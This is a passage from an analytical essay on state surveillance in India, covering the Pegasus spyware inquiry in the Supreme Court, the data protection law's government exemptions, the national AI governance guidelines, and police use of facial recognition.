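The day after the first reports, Vaishnaw (2021) told parliament that they were sensational and that their appearance on the eve of a session could not be a coincidence. He said earlier claims about Pegasus and WhatsApp had no factual basis either. He mainly argued that existing laws and oversight made illegal surveillance impossible. A defence minister later said that his ministry had made no transaction with NSO. Business Standard observed that this did not rule out a purchase by another part of government.

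The better argument came from the solicitor general, Tushar Mehta, who told the Supreme Court that the government could not let terrorists know which software it used. A normal wiretap can't reach suspects who plan attacks over encrypted apps, so a state has good reason to want access to their phones. If the state confirms that it owns a particular tool, suspects can test for it or change devices. If it denied owning one tool and stayed silent about the next, the silence would hint that it owned the second. He accepted some examination, offering to answer questions before an expert committee that the government would appoint.

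This justifies keeping targets and methods out of the newspapers, but it is a weaker reason to withhold them from a court, which can read evidence in private. Vaishnaw's point about existing law is also weak when the overseers have two seconds to review each order.

### The case in the Supreme Court

The lawyer Manohar Lal Sharma filed the first petition. Rediff's *Plea filed in SC seeking SIT probe into Pegasus snooping row* (2021) reported it the day after Mehta's column. The extracts from the petition in LatestLaws repeat the column's opening almost word for word, including its definition of privacy. Journalists, activists and a member of parliament soon filed their own petitions.

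In August 2021 the government submitted what it called a limited affidavit, a short statement that denied all the allegations without saying whether it had used Pegasus. In September it declined to add more. On 27 October the judges ordered an inquiry. The Quint's *'State Can't Get Free Pass by Saying National Security'* quoted their reasoning that, with "no specific denial" from the government, they had to accept that the petitioners had a case worth examining. They also refused to let the government choose the investigators. The lawyer Apar Gupta told the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2021) that the judges had noted a real possibility that an Indian agency was responsible and a lack of progress in any official investigation.

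The court appointed three technical experts under a retired judge, R. V. Raveendran. They took evidence from 13 people, examined 29 phones that their owners had volunteered, and reported in July 2022. The chief justice read out parts of the findings that August. The experts had found malware on five of the phones but could not confirm that it was Pegasus. The government had not cooperated, according to Editorji's *SC-appointed Pegasus probe panel*.

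According to CPJ's *Zero-click spyware* (2022), a ruling party spokesman told reporters that the court had found no conclusive evidence of Pegasus on the phones. He was right about the 29 phones, but the result is little evidence of whether the government used Pegasus. Such spyware can erase its traces, and some owners handed over their phones long after the suspected attack. Even a positive test would have shown only what was on a phone, not who put it there. Purchase records and interception orders, which the government held, could help to establish who did. The court sealed the report, so outside experts cannot compare the committee's methods with Amnesty's.

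The judges took up the case again in April 2025. Justice Surya Kant, who had sat on the 2021 bench, said there was nothing wrong with a country having spyware and that the question was whom it was used against. NDTV quoted the bench as saying that use against "a civil society person" would be looked into. According to Supreme Court Observer, Justice Kant refused to publish anything touching on national security but suggested that individuals could ask the court whether the experts had found spyware on their phones and get a yes or no answer.

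That would help the owner of an infected phone, though it would not tell her who was responsible. It would not help the contacts Mehta worried about. A source whose messages were read on a journalist's phone never gave the experts a phone to examine, so has no result to request.

The judges adjourned until 30 July 2025. Supreme Court Observer's case page, last updated that month, lists the case as pending with no further hearing date, and it appears to remain undecided in 2026. Mehta had complained in 2017 that the courts put off privacy cases. In the Pegasus case they acted quickly at first but then left the report sealed for years.

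### What the WhatsApp lawsuit added

The petitioners returned to court in 2025 with new evidence from the United States. WhatsApp had sued NSO in 2019 for using its service to attack about 1,400 users, and an American judge had found NSO liable. Open's *The Return of Pegasus* reported that WhatsApp had broken down 1,223 of the targets by country. India had 100, second only to Mexico's 456.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Vaishnaw's statement that the WhatsApp reports had no factual basis. They cover only one method of hacking phones, used in one campaign in 2019, so the number of Indians targeted over several years could be much higher. The figures record where the targets were but do not identify the client that chose them.

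### Which claims need proof

The evidence that an Indian agency used Pegasus is substantial but circumstantial. NSO sells to governments, and many of the listed Indians mattered mainly in domestic politics. CPJ reported that a former home secretary said the spyware was "available and used" in India. ThePrint cited a New York Times investigation that called Pegasus the "centrepiece" of a 2017 defence deal with Israel. No public purchase record or forensic result links an infected phone to an Indian agency.

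Mehta's account of privacy does not depend on that proof. If surveillance wrongs people by using them for someone else's purposes, it wrongs them no matter who operates it. His point about contacts depends only on how the spyware works, and Amnesty's tests show that the spyware reached Indian phones.

His claims about institutions need more care. A reasonable suspicion can make a judge cautious or a voter cynical even without proof, and the October 2021 order supports the view that this suspicion was reasonable. But nobody has produced evidence that spyware changed the outcome of the harassment case or an election. Mehta made only the weaker claim about the court, at least in the paragraph that survives in his own words.

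The argument about a weak state depends on who the client was. If an Indian agency bought Pegasus, India relied on a foreign vendor for some of its most sensitive work. If a foreign government used it to spy on Indian ministers and election officials, India did not rely on the vendor, but its failure to protect them was worse. In that case, one would expect the government to want an inquiry more than anyone, so its refusal to cooperate with the court's experts would be hard to explain.

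The government's refusal to tell the committee whether it had ever used Pegasus is also the best evidence for Mehta's wider claim that citizens become visible while the state does not. Twenty-nine people had given the same committee their phones to find out whether someone had spied on them.

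## Artificial intelligence and the power of the Indian state

In February 2026 India hosted the international AI Impact Summit in Delhi. Mehta published his column on AI that week, on 21 February, but did not mention the summit. The column is about why so many countries have turned against globalisation, and he brings up India only near the end. He does not seem to have written columns on India's data protection act or on facial recognition, so readers can only infer his views on them.

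Mehta set out two explanations. In the familiar one, globalisation made countries richer overall, but governments failed to compensate people who lost factory jobs or whose wages stalled. The remedy is a better welfare state, and relations between governments and companies need not change. In the other, which he admitted was "more conspiratorial", technology has changed what big companies want. Manufacturers could move production to wherever wages were low, so governments had to keep them happy. AI makes companies less mobile because data centres, chip factories and power grids stay where they are, and their owners need good relations with the government there.

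Personal data gives companies and the state a further reason to cooperate. Companies use AI to set individual prices, predict what customers will do and judge risks as they arise. To do this on a large scale, they depend on the state for legal permission and access to data, and the state can use what they collect. In Mehta's words, "Capital extracts data; the state gains surveillance capacity." He added that civilian and military technologies are converging and that governments now compete to control chips, cloud computing and AI models. He saw this most clearly in China, but also in American export controls and chip subsidies.

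Mehta did not fully accept the second explanation. He wrote that it "certainly overstates the coherence of the transformation", because markets, labour and trade between countries still matter, and he left open which explanation would last. Yet in his closing sentence he treats AI as having already changed relations between states and capital. He seems surer that this change is happening than that it explains the backlash. His evidence is thin, and he himself called it indirect. He noted that nationalist movements do little to redistribute wealth and that the tech industry has lost its old enthusiasm for a world without governments, but neither observation shows a government getting data from a company.

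### Companies as partners of the executive

In Mehta's earlier columns, companies were mostly suppliers, such as the vendors who shared data with government agencies or the foreign firms that sold spyware. In 2026 he described them as having their own reasons to align with the state. Companies can also protect people from a state. WhatsApp sued NSO over attacks on its users, and a phone company that receives an interception order at least knows about the interception. A company that depends on the government for electricity, land and access to data has more to lose by opposing it. Mehta did not spell this out, but it follows from what he wrote.

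India is already building partnerships of this kind. By August 2025 the government was offering start-ups and researchers more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, at subsidised rates, according to the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which a committee drafted for the electronics ministry. The government was also supporting four start-ups to build Indian models. It was providing 60% of this support as equity, so the state may end up owning part of companies whose models its own departments use. A separate cluster of 3,000 chips was under construction for "sovereign and strategic applications".

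However, a company that cannot move its data centre is also easier to regulate, because it can no longer threaten to leave over a strict privacy law. Whether a government uses that power to protect citizens or to watch them depends on parties, courts and voters, which Mehta emphasised in 2017.

Much of the investment has also yet to arrive in India. *India’s AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* (Sinha, 2026) described the summit as a trade event where the government sought private money, with more than $200 billion expected over two years. Sinha also noted that India has often dropped tough digital policies under pressure from lobbyists and the United States. Mehta's claim that the threat of exit no longer disciplines governments seems premature for India, because companies that have not yet built there can still stay away, even if those that have built may be unable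 to leave.

### What binds the state

Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, six years after the Supreme Court recognised the right to privacy. The Act requires companies and public bodies to have consent or another lawful ground for using someone's data, to keep the data secure, and in most cases to correct or delete it on request. A Data Protection Board can impose fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees.

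The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025 and gave organisations eighteen months to prepare for most of the duties, which would start in May 2027 on that timetable. Civilsdaily, a site for civil service exam candidates, notes that the duties on processing data are not yet in force. The Act and the rules are binding law, but their main protections do not yet apply.

Once they start, they will bind the state less tightly than they bind companies. A welfare office may use data that someone gave for one benefit to provide another without asking again, but the rules require it to use only the data it needs and to make reasonable efforts to keep that data accurate. Police investigating a crime need not ask people for consent, show them their records or correct those records.

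Section 17 contains the broadest exemption for government bodies. It lets the central government release an entire agency from the Act by publishing a notification, on grounds such as national security and public order. LiveLaw's *The Structural Hole In India's Data Protection Law* accepts that these aims are legitimate and that the section formally meets the requirement of a law, but objects that the government never has to show that it needs a particular exemption or that the intrusion is proportionate. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *India’s Latest Draft Bill on Data Protection*, discussing an earlier draft of the law, explained that judges cannot easily weigh an intrusion against its purpose if the government need not give its reasons.

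Some exemption is normal. European data protection law does not cover national security either, but it gives the police a separate set of rules, whereas the Indian Act mostly removes the rules without replacing them.

Two other provisions bear on Mehta's argument. The government can require a company to hand over personal data in the interest of national security and forbid it to reveal that it has done so, which makes the company the state's partner whether it wants to be or not. The Act also amended the Right to Information Act of 2005, which lets citizens request government records. Officials could previously withhold personal information only by showing that it was unrelated to public activity, or that releasing it would invade someone's privacy without good reason. They can now withhold any personal information, although they may still release it if the public interest outweighs the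 harm. A law meant to protect citizens' privacy has therefore made officials harder to scrutinise, which is close to what Mehta complained of in 2017.

The AI guidelines, which the electronics ministry published on 5 November 2025, are voluntary. The committee concluded that India does not need a separate AI law at this stage, because existing laws on data, consumer protection and crime already cover many of the risks. It asked companies to publish reports on the risks of their systems, set up complaint procedures and adopt technical standards. According to ANI's *India AI Governance Guidelines*, Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, has said that the guidelines do not allow unrestricted use of high-risk AI. But because the guidelines are voluntary, any prohibition has to come from another law.

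### The government's case

Modi told the summit on 19 February that AI must not reduce people to "mere data points or raw material". In the English text published by PMINDIA, the prime minister's official website, he called for transparent rules and robust oversight, and said that data belongs to those who generate it. He also argued that AI should be a shared good rather than a monopoly, and that publishing code makes it safer because more people can find its faults.

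The guidelines contain a more practical argument. Many Indians who cannot comfortably use an English website, or any website, could speak to a service in their own language. AI makes such services possible in farming, health and education, and building them on India's digital public infrastructure can keep them cheap. The committee saw this as a model for other poor countries, which cannot afford to build everything from the beginning.

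The case for light regulation is that officials don't yet know which harms from AI will matter most, so detailed rules written today might burden small Indian companies and still miss those harms. The committee therefore proposed voluntary standards, some of which regulators could later make compulsory, and a national database of AI incidents. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said the government had deliberately avoided prescriptive rules and would consult widely and strengthen existing laws, according to Mondaq's *MeitY releases India AI Governance Guidelines with deliberate focus on enabling innovation*.

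Defenders also argue that good design can partly substitute for law. In *Data Breach Is A Fact Of Life In An Increasingly Digital World*, Rahul Matthan, a technology lawyer who later served on the guidelines committee, told Iyer (2023) that India's shared digital systems were a new approach to data governance. The committee's example is a consent system like the one account aggregators use, in which a company cannot get a person's data without that person's permission. Such a system has an advantage over a rule that someone has to enforce afterwards, but a police force with its own cameras and photographs can bypass it.

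### Gupta's criticism

Apar Gupta, the lawyer who founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, thought the summit showed whose interests the policy served. Gupta (2026), in *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, analysed the summit's 793 public events. Government bodies helped organise about 40% of them, and multinational companies and industry associations accounted for another 35%. Chief executives had a round table and leaders had a plenary, but labour leaders and human rights groups had nothing comparable. The titles of the main sessions mostly left out words such as "surveillance", "caste" and "accountability".

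These figures fit Mehta's view that companies and the state are growing closer, but they are weak evidence for it. Gupta called his keyword analysis rough, and a session titled "Infrastructure" may include a good discussion of surveillance. He also wrote the day before the summit opened. Large companies attend most technology conferences, including in countries with strict privacy laws.

His legal criticism is stronger. He argued that the data protection act gives the government an "unguided power" to exempt the public sector, and that the change to the information law makes it harder to investigate or report on India's digital systems. He also pointed out that India's AI policy documents leave out policing and welfare, where a mistake can put someone in jail or take away their rations.

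The guidelines support his last point. One annex lists seven AI harms, including deepfakes, misleading advertisements and discrimination in hiring, and matches them to existing laws. None of the seven involves a police force or a welfare office. The committee recommended training the police to detect crimes that other people commit with AI. It also wanted the government's AI Safety Institute to work with private companies on tools for law enforcement, the kind of partnership Mehta described.

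Gupta wants AI rules that respect rights. Mehta wrote that countries now compete mainly over how far states and large firms can "fuse" around infrastructure, data, energy and defence, rather than over whether regulation is light or heavy. If he is right, such rules may not be enough, because the government that has to enforce them also benefits from the data.

### Facial recognition in Delhi

Delhi's police first adopted facial recognition to help find missing children. By 2020 they were using it to identify and track people protesting against a new citizenship law, according to Oxford Human Rights Hub's *AI, Surveillance and Privacy in India*. The law gives several religious groups from neighbouring countries a faster route to citizenship but leaves out Muslims. Police also used the software to investigate the riots in Delhi that February, in which 53 people died. In March the home minister,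 Amit Shah, told parliament that it had identified more than 1,100 people. DFRLab's *The global AI industry is intensifying mass surveillance in India* (2020) counted at least 17 Indian police departments that had adopted or proposed such systems by that September.

Facial recognition software turns a face into a list of numbers, compares it with faces in a database, and scores how similar each pair is. Bar and Bench's *Surveillance without statute* reported that Delhi Police count any score above 80% as a positive identification, based on records that the Internet Freedom Foundation obtained through an information request.

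The chance that the police have the right person depends partly on how many faces they search, so an 80% score does not mean an 80% chance. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons. Searching 10 million photographs for one face would then produce about 100 wrong matches. With a higher threshold, the police would get fewer wrong matches but also miss more of the people they are looking for. Officers who treat a match as a lead and look for other evidence should catch most errors before anyone goes to jail, but if they treat it as proof, an innocent person may have to explain why she resembles someone in a crowd.

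Mehta has not written about this case, but the four questions he asked about Aadhaar in 2017 apply to it.

A protester can refuse consent to a camera only by staying at home or covering her face, and even covering her face may not work. An activist in Telangana went to the state's high court after police told him to take off his Covid mask so that they could photograph him, according to Biometric Update's *What is the private sector's role in facial recognition use*. But consent is the wrong test for most police work, since no suspect would give it. A law that limits when police may search for a face, or a judge who approves each search, could replace it.

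Data sharing is a clearer problem. Shah said that officials had loaded photographs from voter cards and driving licences into the system. People had provided those photographs to vote and drive, and the police then used them to search a crowd. This is the kind of mission creep Mehta feared, though it did not involve Aadhaar. *From Protests to Chai, Facial Recognition is Creeping up on us* (Marda, 2020) describes a home ministry plan for a national system that would go further, comparing images from CCTV cameras, newspapers and raids with the national crime database.

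The Supreme Court's 2017 privacy test first requires a law, but Civilsdaily notes that no statute governs the state's use of facial recognition. A 2022 law lets police collect more kinds of records, but only from specified groups such as people under arrest, not from everyone in a street. Finding rioters is plainly a legitimate aim, but identifying people for attending a peaceful protest is much harder to justify.

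Remedies may be the weakest point. If the software wrongly matches a woman and the police arrest her, she may never learn that it played a part. Even when the data protection Act takes full effect, she will not be able to use it to see or correct the record, because it exempts criminal investigations. The Act also provides no compensation for victims. She can go to court, but she would first have to find out what happened.

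Demand for cameras also comes from outside Modi's government. An essay in The Wire recalled that in December 2021 Delhi's chief minister, from a rival party, announced 140,000 cameras and boasted that the city was far ahead of London and New York. Such public enthusiasm supports Mehta's view that citizens often ask for surveillance, though people who want a camera on a dark street may not want the police to search for faces at a protest.

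### Can safeguards come later?

The government's approach depends on being able to add safeguards as evidence of harm appears, which sometimes works. Courts have ordered the state to provide alternatives for people who cannot complete a face or iris scan, according to SFLC.in's *Examining the legality of deploying facial recognition technologies in social welfare contexts*. In Lucknow, officials dropped a trial of software meant to read emotions from faces after people doubted its accuracy, but the wider camera network stayed in place.

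But the evidence comes from early mistakes that have already harmed people. Reuters Institute's *How journalists can hold algorithms accountable in India* describes a family identity database in Haryana that listed living people as dead, which cut off their benefits overnight. In Telangana, software that matched records across databases wrongly denied rations to thousands, and restoring a ration card later does not replace missed meals.

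Safeguards can also take a long time to arrive. If the data protection act takes full effect in May 2027, it will do so nearly ten years after the Supreme Court's privacy ruling, and Delhi's police did not wait for the act. Even the consultancy MicroSave (2026), which thinks AI can improve public services and widen inclusion, argues that it will do so only if the government pays early for audits, complaint procedures and human oversight.

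The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for a start-up's farming app than for the police or a ration office. A farmer who gets bad advice can stop using the app, and the company has a reason to fix it. If a government system wrongly lists someone as dead, she cannot switch to another system.

### Can the executive oversee itself?

The guidelines leave enforcement to the ministries and regulators already responsible for each field. This makes sense for banks, which the central bank can supervise from outside, but less sense for the police. The home ministry controls Delhi's force and proposed the national facial recognition system, and the guidelines would also make it responsible for governing AI in its own field. The committee proposed an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy, chaired by the government's chief scientific adviser, with members from ministries, regulators and official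 advisory bodies. The home ministry would have a seat, but the suggested list includes no judge, opposition politician or civil society group.

Defenders of this arrangement can reply that courts and parliament remain outside it, and that officials know more about their own systems than a new regulator would. The second point is doubtful, since the committee itself wrote that officials often lack the technical knowledge to assess AI purchases or oversee their use.

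The Data Protection Board might have provided an outside check. In 2022 the Carnegie Endowment welcomed the lighter approach of a draft of the Act, which left the board to work out standards case by case. Because the board would have this discretion, Carnegie considered its independence from the executive critical. B. N. Srikrishna, the retired judge who had led the government's committee on data protection, wanted an independent authority and said the draft gave "too much margin to the government", according to IAPP's *Retired justice calls out DPDPB government exemption* (2023). Under the Act as passed, the central government appoints the board's members. Even an independent board would have no power over an agency that the government had exempted.

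Other countries have at least written down how public bodies should use algorithms. The Indian guidelines include New Zealand's Algorithm Charter in their survey of foreign rules but do not propose an Indian version. The charter sets out six commitments for government agencies on matters such as transparency and human oversight.
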